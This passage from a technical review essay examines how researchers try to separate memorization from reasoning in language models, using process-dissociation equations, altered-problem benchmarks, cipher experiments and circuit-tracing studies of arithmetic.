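The remembered answer is correct in the inclusion test and wrong in the exclusion test, so *I* is 0.90 and *E* is 0.15. The equations give *R* = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and *A* = 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. They also predict how often the model will give each kind of answer to the altered problems:

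| Answer to the altered problem | Formula | Prediction | A result that contradicts it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New correct answer | *R* | 75% | 65% |
| Old answer | (1 − *R*)*A* | 15% | 15% |
| Another wrong answer | (1 − *R*)(1 − *A*) | 10% | 20% |

Invariance has failed if the model gets 65% of the altered problems right and gives a wrong answer other than the old one on 20%. Under the equations, the model makes this kind of error only when both processes fail. Both fail on 10% of the original problems, because the model gets 90% of those right. If each process were equally strong in both tests, and overlapped with the other equally often, these errors would also occur on 10% of the altered problems.

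This check doesn't assume independence. For any overlap *B*, the model gives the new correct answer with probability *R* and the old answer with probability *A* − *B*. The sum, *R* + *A* − *B*, is the predicted accuracy on the original problems. In the example, 65% and 15% add up to 80% instead of 90%.

Jacoby's word-stem test has no such check. A person who writes "elapse" may have recollected "elastic" and avoided it, or may not have thought of "elastic" at all. The altered problem separates these cases because successful reasoning produces its own answer. This adds a third independent rate, while the equations still have only two unknowns.

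The check can also pass by accident. A model that gave 65% correct answers and 25% old ones would still total 90%, even if its reasoning had become weaker and its recall stronger. And a failed check doesn't show which process changed. The new numbers might make the arithmetic harder, or the altered wording might be a weaker cue for the old answer. To find out, researchers can give both versions to models that have seen neither. If those models also do worse on the altered problems, the altered problems are probably harder.

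Researchers could instead replace invariance with a weaker assumption. *Parametric Order Constraints in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* (2014) shows how to take a tree in which one probability can't exceed another and rewrite it as an equivalent tree without that restriction. Suppose recall is equally strong in both tests, and reasoning is no stronger on the altered problems than on the originals. The results in the last column then give *A* = 0.43, with *R* = 0.83 on the original problems and 0.65 on the altered ones. But estimating these three unknowns uses all three rates, so no data are left to check the assumptions.

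The equations also assume that recall can supply the answer whenever reasoning fails, but a model that makes an arithmetic mistake may give the wrong number instead. Suppose this happens on 5% of the problems in the original example. Recall could then supply the answer on only 20% of them, rather than 25%. It produces the old answer on 15%, so *A* is 0.75 instead of 0.60.

Fascendini and colleagues tested models on riddles and altered versions of them. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. For the equations to fit these scores, the models would have to give the original riddle's answer to 34.2% of the altered riddles and another wrong answer to 15.1%. People found the altered riddles much easier than the originals, which is a reason to doubt invariance here.

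### Fast and slow answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate the contributions of knowledge and reasoning in 15 models with two prompts. The "fast" prompt told the model to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no reasoning. The "slow" prompt told most of the models to work through the question at length first. They took accuracy with the fast prompt as the contribution of knowledge, and the change in accuracy from fast to slow thinking as the contribution of reasoning.

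On MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions across many subjects, slow thinking raised accuracy by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics. It lowered accuracy by 3.0 points in political science.

A small change in accuracy can hide larger changes in both directions. Llama 3 70B got 81.1% of the questions right with fast thinking and 82.4% with slow thinking, so reasoning's contribution was only 1.3 points. But slow thinking corrected wrong answers on 7.2% of the questions and replaced right answers with wrong ones on another 5.9%. It corrected 38.1% of the answers that the model got wrong with fast thinking.

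This method isn't process dissociation, because the same answer is correct under both prompts. When recall and reasoning could each produce the answer to a question, the method attributes it to recall alone. In the earlier example of 100 questions, it would attribute only 20 answers to reasoning, which could have produced 60.

The subtraction also assumes that a single-letter answer involves no reasoning. Greenblatt's tests of multi-step questions without a chain of thought make this doubtful. Yang and colleagues further assume that slow thinking starts from the fast answer and adjusts it, but their slow prompt doesn't include that answer. In two models, they found that activity under the fast and slow prompts was similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. This fits their account, but the difference between the prompts could also have caused the divergence.

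Researchers came closer to an exclusion test when they added a sentence to mathematics questions suggesting a randomly chosen wrong option. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 39% to 8% with fast thinking and from 62% to 40% with slow thinking. Researchers could complete the pair with a matching test that suggested the correct option, then count how often the model chose the suggested option in each test. However, the automatic process would be following a hint rather than recalling an answer from training.

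### Repeated words

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) looked for automatic and controlled processing in how models respond to repeated words. They compared base models, trained only to predict text, with instruct models, trained further to follow instructions. The 15 models had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights.

In the first experiment, models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with a gap of 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. By the fourth appearance, the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's had risen about 150-fold to 980-fold in the seven base models, and the length of the gap had no detectable effect. Most of the eight instruct models improved less, and in five of them the benefit clearly faded as the gap grew. In two, repetition made the correct answer less likely.

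Forty people did the same task with ten of the nouns. Their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds with repetition. This benefit also faded as more words came between repetitions, but repetition never hurt their performance. In a second experiment, the models filled gaps in sentences, and the difference between base and instruct models appeared again. Another 38 people supplied the target word 11.2% of the time without seeing it first, 28.4% after one exposure and 41.7% after three.

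Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically and instruct models process them in a controlled way. But an effect that fades with distance is weak evidence of control. People's faster responses to repeated words would also count as controlled by that standard, yet psychologists have long used such effects to study automatic influences. Ren and Wang also acknowledge that the later training may simply have taught the instruct models to avoid repetition.

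The closest they came to an exclusion test was swapping the labels. Models first learned to answer A for living things and B for nonliving things, or the reverse, and then had to switch. If practiced words automatically triggered the old label, models should have made more errors on them after the swap. Three of the seven base models did significantly better on practiced words than on new ones, and the other four also did better, but not significantly. No instruct model showed a significant benefit from practice. Something about the word itself seems to have carried over in the base models, but the old label did not compete with the new one as strongly as an exclusion test requires.

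The researchers checked that the contrast between base and instruct versions of Llama 3 held when they reworded the prompt. They did not estimate *R* or *A*, so they had no reason to test independence or invariance.

### Moral dilemmas

The CNI model, which separates consequences, norms and a preference for inaction, is the closest relative of process dissociation that researchers have fitted to language models. Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, used 12 scenarios in four versions each. In one, a president can approve or veto a ransom for a kidnapped journalist, and the kidnappers will spend the money on either food or weapons. Three models judged each of the 48 dilemmas ten times. These are the estimates when the prompt told the models that nobody could observe their decision:

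| | Consequences (*C*) | Norms (*N*) | Inaction (*I*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | .00 | .50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | .05 | .61 | .82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .00 | .21 | .21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influenced the models and consequences hardly did. They report no test of how well the CNI model fits overall, though one is possible because the model has only three unknowns to fit four rates. Qwen's results suggest a problem with the fit. When the norm called for acting, Qwen accepted the action in 41.7% of cases if the consequences were good and 58.3% if they were bad. The estimates in the table predict 50% in both cases, because *C* can't be negative.

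The ten repetitions also added very little information, because the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the program selects tokens, to zero. Of the 24 acceptance rates they report for models deciding alone, 23 are multiples of one twelfth, as expected if a model gave the same answer to a dilemma all ten times. If so, each rate rests on 12 separate judgments instead of 120, and intervals that treat the repetitions as independent are too narrow.

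Answering "yes" always meant accepting the action, so a general tendency to say "no" would look like a preference for inaction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which models had a systematic yes–no bias that people did not have. Rewording half the questions so that "no" meant acting would help separate this bias from a preference for inaction. Wu and Deng also did not test invariance, which did not hold for people in a study of similar dilemmas.

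Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave the CNI dilemmas to six models, alone and in groups, but drew their conclusions from 1-to-7 acceptability ratings instead of fitted values of *C*, *N* and *I*. Across all models, group discussion raised the ratings significantly only in the version where both consequences and norms favored acting. They interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences. But a higher *C*, a higher *N* or a lower *I* would each make acting more likely in that version, so the result doesn't show that sensitivity to consequences increased.

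### What is easier and harder with a model

A researcher can repeat a test on a model many times with the same memory, which Jacoby and Shrout could only imagine doing with people. Starting a new conversation for every question keeps each trial from affecting the next. With 400 answers to each version of a problem, a rate of 15% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The researcher could then estimate *R* and *A* for each problem separately, avoiding aggregation bias across problems.

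Repeating a question helps only if the computation varies between runs. When a model answers with a single token and no chain of thought, it does the same forward pass every time, and randomness enters only when the program selects the token. Neither recall nor reasoning differs between runs, so it makes no sense to ask whether recall succeeds more often in the runs where reasoning fails. With a chain of thought, an early random choice changes the text that the model continues from, so reasoning can succeed in one run and fail in another.

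Invariance is harder to justify for models than for people. An exclusion instruction becomes part of the model's input and can change recall as well as reasoning. Small additions can have large effects, as the wrong hints did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Altering a problem avoids the extra instruction but still changes the input, which is why the third kind of answer is so useful.

Researchers also haven't agreed on what in a model corresponds to the intention that guides Jacoby's controlled process. It could be following the prompt, writing a chain of thought, or taking account of context, as Ren and Wang suggest. A model can do one of these without the others. For example, it might write a long chain of thought and still fail to follow an instruction to ignore knowledge from its training.

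The altered-problem test avoids the question of intention by defining *R* in terms of the altered problem's correct answer. But a model could reach that answer by a shortcut, or recall it if the altered problem appeared in its training text. *R* would then include answers that didn't come from reasoning.

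## How much do models depend on having met the material before?

Most researchers who alter familiar problems measure the familiarity gap instead of estimating *R* and *A*. This gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on material it has probably met in training and its accuracy on matched material it can't have met. A gap means that something about the familiar version helped the model, but not necessarily a stored answer.

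### New names and numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues built 100 templates from school mathematics problems and filled them with new names and numbers. The models' accuracy varied noticeably between versions of the same problem and fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant detail also lowered it. The models tested are now more than two years old, but later studies have used the same design.

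Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, proposed a memorization score for data of this kind. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is who from what each person says. The score is:

accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the proportion of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a small change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and, after a small change to each one, still solves 72 of those 90. The consistency ratio is 72/90 = 0.80, and the score is 0.90 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.18, because the model solved 18 of the 100 puzzles in their original form but not after the change.

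The score leaves out puzzles that a model gets wrong in their original form but solves when they are altered. If the same model also solves 4 such puzzles, its accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, so the familiarity gap is 14 points instead of 18. An unreliable model can also get a high score without remembering anything. If it has a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, original or altered, its score is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, although its familiarity gap is zero.

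A model that memorizes may also be learning to reason. When Xie and colleagues trained models further on these puzzles, the models memorized heavily but also consistently improved on puzzles outside the training set.

### The same questions about invented people and places

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the approach of *GSM-Symbolic* to longer texts. They collected 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program and Toyota, and prepared 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing the people, places, organizations, numbers and dates. One fictitious question asks how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, in 1938, and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council, in 1949.

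The replacements followed rules that preserved the logic of each text. If a document listed 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Dates stayed in the same order, and numbers stayed fairly close to the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, and human reviewers corrected almost half of them.

A quarter of the 1,200 questions ask for a fact stated in the document. The rest require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other inference. Within each of these four types, the replacements change the correct answer in a third of the questions and leave it the same in another third. In the remaining third, the document doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so.

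The researchers tested nine models and told them to use only the document. In the table, "lost" is the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly in the original version but not in the fictitious one, and "gained" is the reverse. Both are derived from Tighidet and colleagues' figures for how often answers changed. The last column covers only reasoning questions whose correct answer changed, and gives the percentage of failures in which the model gave the old factual answer.

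| Model | Original | Fictitious | Gap | Lost | Gained | Old answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
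| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 5.3 | 13.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 2.5 |

Every model did better on the originals, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. The "lost" column corresponds to Xie and colleagues' memorization score. For the less reliable models, it is much larger than this gap. OLMo 3 Think lost 13.7% of the questions but gained 8.3%, so much of its apparent memorization was probably ordinary inconsistency.

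These models differ in how much they depend on familiarity, but the ranking changes with the measure. OLMo 3 Think has the largest gap in percentage points, but Claude's error rate grew by the largest factor, 1.78, because Claude made so few errors on the original documents.

The overall gaps are modest partly because they average over all three forms of question. On reasoning questions whose correct answer changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, and the fall was statistically significant for all nine models. When the correct answer stayed the same, the change ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and only three models did significantly worse. OLMo 3 Instruct was 4.2 points better at recognizing that a fictitious document did not contain the answer to a reasoning question, perhaps because it had no remembered answer to give.

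### A benefit without the old answer

Models rarely gave the original answer to the fictitious question, though they would be expected to do so often if they were recalling a stored answer instead of reasoning. On reasoning questions whose answers differed between the two versions, Claude was right about 97% of the time in the original version and 89% in the fictitious one. If reasoning and recall were each as strong in the fictitious version as in the original, the equations for altered problems predict that Claude would give the old answer to about 8% of the fictitious questions. It did so for only about 0.2%. Its other wrong answers matched neither version's correct answer.

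Familiarity can therefore help a model without making it repeat the old answer. Knowing how the people, missions and dates of the Apollo program fit together may help a model find the right passage in a document about the program, or keep track of who did what, even if it has never seen the question. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro apply a distinction from psychology between verbatim memory, which is exact recall, and gist memory, which keeps the general meaning. The model's knowledge of Apollo in this example would be gist memory.

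Recall may still have helped models answer some of the originals correctly. For instance, a model might use a remembered date to confirm the one in the document, but ignore it when the two conflict. Recall would then have raised the original score, even though the old answer would almost never appear among the failures. The low rates in the table are better evidence that recall seldom overrides the document than that it plays no part.

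Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether the invented names had removed the cues for recall. They kept the real names in the documents and changed only the numbers and dates. The old answer still accounted for just 2.0% to 3.2% of the four tested models' failures on reasoning questions.

Another test used the 400 questions whose correct answers never changed. Replacing only the names lowered OLMo 3 Instruct's accuracy by 3.8 points, while replacing only the numbers and dates had no clear effect. Qwen3.5 35B showed the opposite pattern, losing 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. Neither change alone had a detectable effect on OLMo 3 Think's accuracy.

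Most models were slightly less accurate when a document mixed real and invented details than when every detail was invented. Claude's accuracy was 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. Six of the seven models tested showed a similar gain, of 0.4 to 0.9 points. Putting familiar names beside false facts may create a conflict that a wholly invented document avoids, but the gains are too small to establish this.

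If repeated exposure in training caused the gap, documents whose names appear often in the training text might show larger drops. The researchers counted names in OLMo 3 Think's training text and found no clear relationship (*r* = −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). This result doesn't rule out an effect of exposure, because the average frequency of a document's names is a crude measure of what a model knows about the document's subject.

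### More thinking did not close the gap

Reasoning at greater length did not reduce the advantage of familiar material when Tighidet and colleagues compared OLMo 3 Instruct with OLMo 3 Think, which writes a chain of thought. The Think version scored 15.0 points higher on the original reasoning questions and 12.6 points higher on the fictitious ones, so its gap between the two sets was 2.4 points larger. If the model answered from memory because that took less computation than reasoning, the gap should have narrowed.

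They also tested GPT-OSS 20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The gap was 3.1 points with low effort and 4.4 with medium or high effort. These differences were not significant, but there was no sign that more reasoning closed the gap. Accuracy on both versions was lower with high effort than with medium effort.

The gap can remain even with more reasoning if that reasoning uses stored knowledge. A person who knows a subject can make better use of extra time to think about it. Longer reasoning could also correct the same number of errors in both versions without affecting whatever makes invented documents harder.

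Those difficulties may have little to do with reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 9.3 points even when the task was only to find a fact stated in the document and the replacements had changed that fact. Invented names may be harder to process because they break into unusual combinations of tokens. The templates preserve the steps needed to answer a question, but those steps may not be equally easy with strange names.

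### Rewritten tests for software

A rewritten problem may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models tests from Python projects with the expected result hidden. The models had to work out what the program would return, often by following code through several files. An automated tool then changed each test's inputs and ran the unchanged program to find the new result.

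When the models had exactly the files the test used, all of them did worse on the rewritten tests, by 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model, fell from 69.1% to 65.0%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models partly relied on memorization.

This conclusion is doubtful because the tool's task was to design a *more complex* test that accounted for edge cases and different types of data. The new tests could therefore have been harder even for a model that had seen neither version.

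The gap also shrank to at most 2.5 points when the models received files chosen by a keyword search instead of the exact files they needed, and one model did slightly better on the rewritten tests. Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on the original tests fell from 50.8% to 36.0%, and its gap shrank from 8.8 points to 1.3. Recall explains this pattern poorly, because a model that remembered the expected result should still have been able to give it with some files missing. Greater difficulty doesn't obviously explain so large a reduction either.

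### Can a model reconstruct the question?

Instead of changing the questions, researchers can sort them by what a model seems to remember. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models only the answer choices from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each missing question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each question they wrote tested the same knowledge as the original. The models succeeded on 9.3% to 26.8% of the questions.

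On average, models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others, a gap of 7.4 points. When the researchers withheld the answer choices, models correctly answered 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. But in both formats, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for the questions a model could reconstruct as for the others. The gap in points was smaller with the choices because accuracy was already close to its maximum.

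Successful reconstruction was weak evidence of memory. Two raters, both runs of another Claude model, examined 120 successful reconstructions and agreed that 107 could be inferred from the choices and standard medical knowledge. Neither found a distinctive detail of the original question in any reconstruction. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model the first half of a question and asked it to complete the text. Naming the exam the question came from made almost no difference to how closely the completion matched the original.

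Differences in difficulty could produce the gap even if memory played no role. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, of which a model answers 95% correctly and can reconstruct 40%, and 100 hard ones, of which it answers 70% correctly and can reconstruct 10%. Suppose also that within each group, the model is equally accurate on the questions it can reconstruct and those it can't. The reconstructed questions are then 40 easy and 10 hard ones, and the rest are 60 easy and 90 hard ones, so accuracy is 90% on the reconstructed questions and 80% on the rest. Like aggregation bias, this error comes from pooling questions that differ in difficulty.

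When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models' answers to the same question, the association between reconstruction and accuracy disappeared (odds ratio 1.07, *p* = .43). The 7.4-point gap is therefore little evidence that remembering a question helped a model answer it.

Most correct answers also came on questions that the models could not reconstruct, which made up 55.9% to 71.0% of all questions, depending on the model. This weakens the claim that models merely retrieve remembered exams but doesn't refute it, because a model may have seen a question and stored its answer without being able to reconstruct the question from the choices.

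### Memory and difficulty in a cipher

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) chose shift ciphers because the most familiar version of the task is not also the easiest. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW", and the reader decodes it by moving each letter back three places.

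Decoding a shift cipher takes more steps as the shift grows, up to a shift of 13. Beyond that, it is quicker to move forward through the alphabet than back, so a shift of 25 takes only one step. A shift of 13 is also by far the most common in online text, because people on forums use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should therefore do worst at 13, while one that has memorized common ciphers should do unusually well there.

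The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on shift ciphers, using a prompt that asked them to decode one letter at a time. The results showed signs of both reasoning and memory. Accuracy generally fell as the number of steps increased and recovered for the largest shifts, but it jumped at a shift of 13.

The probability of the decoded word also affected accuracy. The answers ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable ones. The cipher requires the same operations in both cases, so GPT-4 was relying partly on what a plausible answer looks like.

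To examine these influences together, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's answers. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, the model is:

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁(log probability of the coded text) + *b*₂(log probability of the answer) + *b*₃(frequency of the shift) + *b*₄(shift) + *b*₅(fewest steps)

The minimum number of steps for a shift of *s* is the smaller of *s* and 26 − *s*. Each coefficient *b* estimates the effect of one predictor with the others held constant. All the predictors except the probability of the coded text had significant effects. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 combined memorization, a preference for probable answers, and a form of reasoning in which each step could go wrong.

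The evidence for memorization depends heavily on the shift of 13. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also common, but they are easy, so a model could do well on them through either memorization or reasoning.

GPT-4's errors support the idea that it had a second way of finding the answer when the shift was 13. When the correct answer was an improbable string and the shift was 13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong in its working but still gave the correct final answer in 19 of 100 cases. With a shift of 4, this happened only once. A preference for ordinary words can't explain how it arrived at a string like "xcbrouw", so it may have gone directly from the coded text to the answer.

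### Why a coefficient is not a share

The regression shows which factors were associated with GPT-4's success, but its coefficients don't show how many correct answers came from memory and how many from reasoning. Each coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so its effect in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. For example, multiplying the odds by about 6.6 raises accuracy by 44 points if it starts at 26%, but by only 8 points if it starts at 90%.

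The share of variation a predictor explains also depends on which questions the researchers choose. If every answer had been a common word, differences in word probability could have explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, even if GPT-4 had relied on probability just as heavily.

To decode a letter with this prompt, GPT-4 had to know the order of the alphabet, which it had learned in training. It needed this knowledge for every shift and every word, so the regression could not estimate the effect of having it. A study can therefore find a small effect of memorization on a task that would be impossible without recall.

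### Tracing individual wrong tokens

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for memorization within a model's written steps. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose training text researchers can search. For each token, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and counted how often each appeared in the training text together with parts of the current context.

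The score is the rank correlation between the probabilities and the counts. It is 1 if the model ranks the candidates in the same order as their frequency in the training text, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The researchers calculated a local score from the words just before the token, a mid-range score from earlier parts of the model's answer, and a long-range score from the prompt.

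In one example, OLMo 2 had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81 and a long-range score of 0.03, so the model's prediction matched what often follows "appearing" much better than the associations with the list.

According to the paper's abstract, local memorization leads to up to 67% of wrong tokens. For each wrong token, the researchers recorded which of the three scores was highest. One score will be highest even if all three are low, so the percentages for the three sources add up to 100% however much or little the model memorized. The figure therefore does not mean that memory caused 67% of the errors and faulty reasoning caused the rest.

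Other results better support a link between memorization and errors. Within faulty steps, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong tokens 31.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a token chosen at random. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on standard versions of the tasks, but lower scores on unusual versions. This resembles the riddles, where memory helped models with the originals and misled them on the altered versions.

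The unusual versions were often harder too. OLMo 2's accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when the researchers used larger numbers, decimals or binary notation. Many people would also find it harder to add in binary. A high score also doesn't prove that the model recalled the token. Common continuations are often common because they are right, so a model that worked out the right token could still rank the candidates in much the same order as their frequency in the training text.

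### Problems with no known answer

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory, using a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions about data, a quantum computer can't answer on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. According to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the proof checker Lean has certified the proof, and human experts have gone through and understood it.

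The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture provides stronger evidence against recall of a whole answer than most of the Erdős problems do. Specialists had followed it closely, so the training text is very unlikely to have contained a proof they had missed.

The model could still have recalled definitions, inequalities and methods from related proofs, and used rules of thumb to decide which method to try next. But a proof of a new theorem needs intermediate results that fit that theorem, each following from what came before. Producing such a proof therefore counts as reasoning under the definition applied to the Dallas question, even if every method in it was already known.

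Estimating how much those known methods contributed is much harder. An open problem has no familiar version on which to test the same model, so researchers can't measure how much familiarity helps. Comparing the proof with earlier papers could show which methods the model might have recalled, but not whether it needed them. To find that out, researchers would have to remove a method from what the model knows and see whether it could still find a proof.

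## Can separate routes to an answer be found inside a network?

Researchers have to find what a model knows before they can remove it. For simple questions, they can trace the activity that leads to an answer, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes.

Such experiments can show that a route exists, that the model uses it, or how much of the answer it supplies. Showing one of these doesn't establish the next, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its answer, and researchers can find that a route affects the answer without being able to measure how much.

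### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in one forward pass, using the two parallel routes described earlier. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how these routes work in *Circuit Tracing*.

Most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second set of units, called features, to reproduce the output of the model's neuron blocks. A penalty kept most features inactive at any one time. Many of the 30 million features respond to something recognizable, such as numbers ending in 6. Replacing the neurons with features gives a model that is easier to interpret but is an imperfect copy of the original. In tests on a smaller model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts.

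For each prompt, the researchers correct for whatever the features miss and hold the attention patterns fixed. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original model. The direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. An attribution graph maps these effects from the prompt to the answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 shows the steps in each route:

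| | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the two numbers | About 36, about 59 | Ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| Features of the combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Features of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. A further path, of medium precision, helps to narrow down the size.

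The network needs the middle row because a single feature can't detect every pair of numbers that adds up to, say, 5. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the total is high enough. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither sum is 5. These two pairs use the same inputs as the first two, so the feature's totals for them add up to the same amount. The model instead has features for particular combinations, such as a 6 and a 9. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it has memorized the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

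Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, but Claude answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Doing the same to the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The two routes can therefore change separately, but the explanation doesn't predict every result.

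The features for 6 plus 9 also affect text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which a stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain.

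These experiments show that Claude uses both routes on these prompts. They don't measure how much each route contributes, and a percentage for each would mean little here because neither route can identify 95 by itself. In the earlier example of 100 questions, by contrast, either process could answer 40 of them without the other. The researchers also chose examples where the method worked. They say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

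### Many small rules instead of one method

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found parallel rules of this kind in four open models. They first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter for a task. They ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its internal activity. They then ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activity with the saved version, and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and that of 38 rose. A large change means the answer depends on what that component carries.

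In Llama 3 8B, a few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the last token, where neurons in the middle and later layers built up the answer. The researchers confirmed this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read the answer from the network's activity. The probe was accurate only at the last token and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

They next replaced the activity of everything outside this set of components with its average, and calculated:

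faithfulness = (score with the circuit only − score with nothing) / (score of the whole model − score with nothing)

Here "circuit" means the selected components, and "nothing" means that every component has its average activity. The result, 0.96, measures the circuit's contribution to the correct token's score, not a percentage of the answers. Because it treats the circuit as one unit, it doesn't show how much each route inside the circuit contributes.

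Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for the model to answer correctly. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Each neuron whose pattern fits the problem adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

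To check that the model uses these rules, the researchers silenced (ablated) all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems the rule should help with, and by less on other problems. Other rules push toward the same answer and can partly make up for the loss, so the 29-point drop does not measure how much the rule contributes. In another model, Pythia 6.9B, silencing just 25 neurons per layer, chosen for each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

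Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization. Under the definitions given earlier, the method has features of both shortcuts and reasoning. Each rule is a shortcut that the model stored in training. But "the result is between 150 and 180" is also an intermediate result that would change with the numbers in the question, and combining many such results to find the answer resembles reasoning.

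### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, looked for similar rules in a different task, comparing quantities. To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a model could first convert 110 cm to 1.1 m. Or it could compare the numbers and the units separately (110 is much larger than 1.2, but a meter is much longer than a centimeter) and weigh the two results against each other.

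For quantities with numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and unit sizes *s*₁ and *s*₂, the correct answer depends on the margin:

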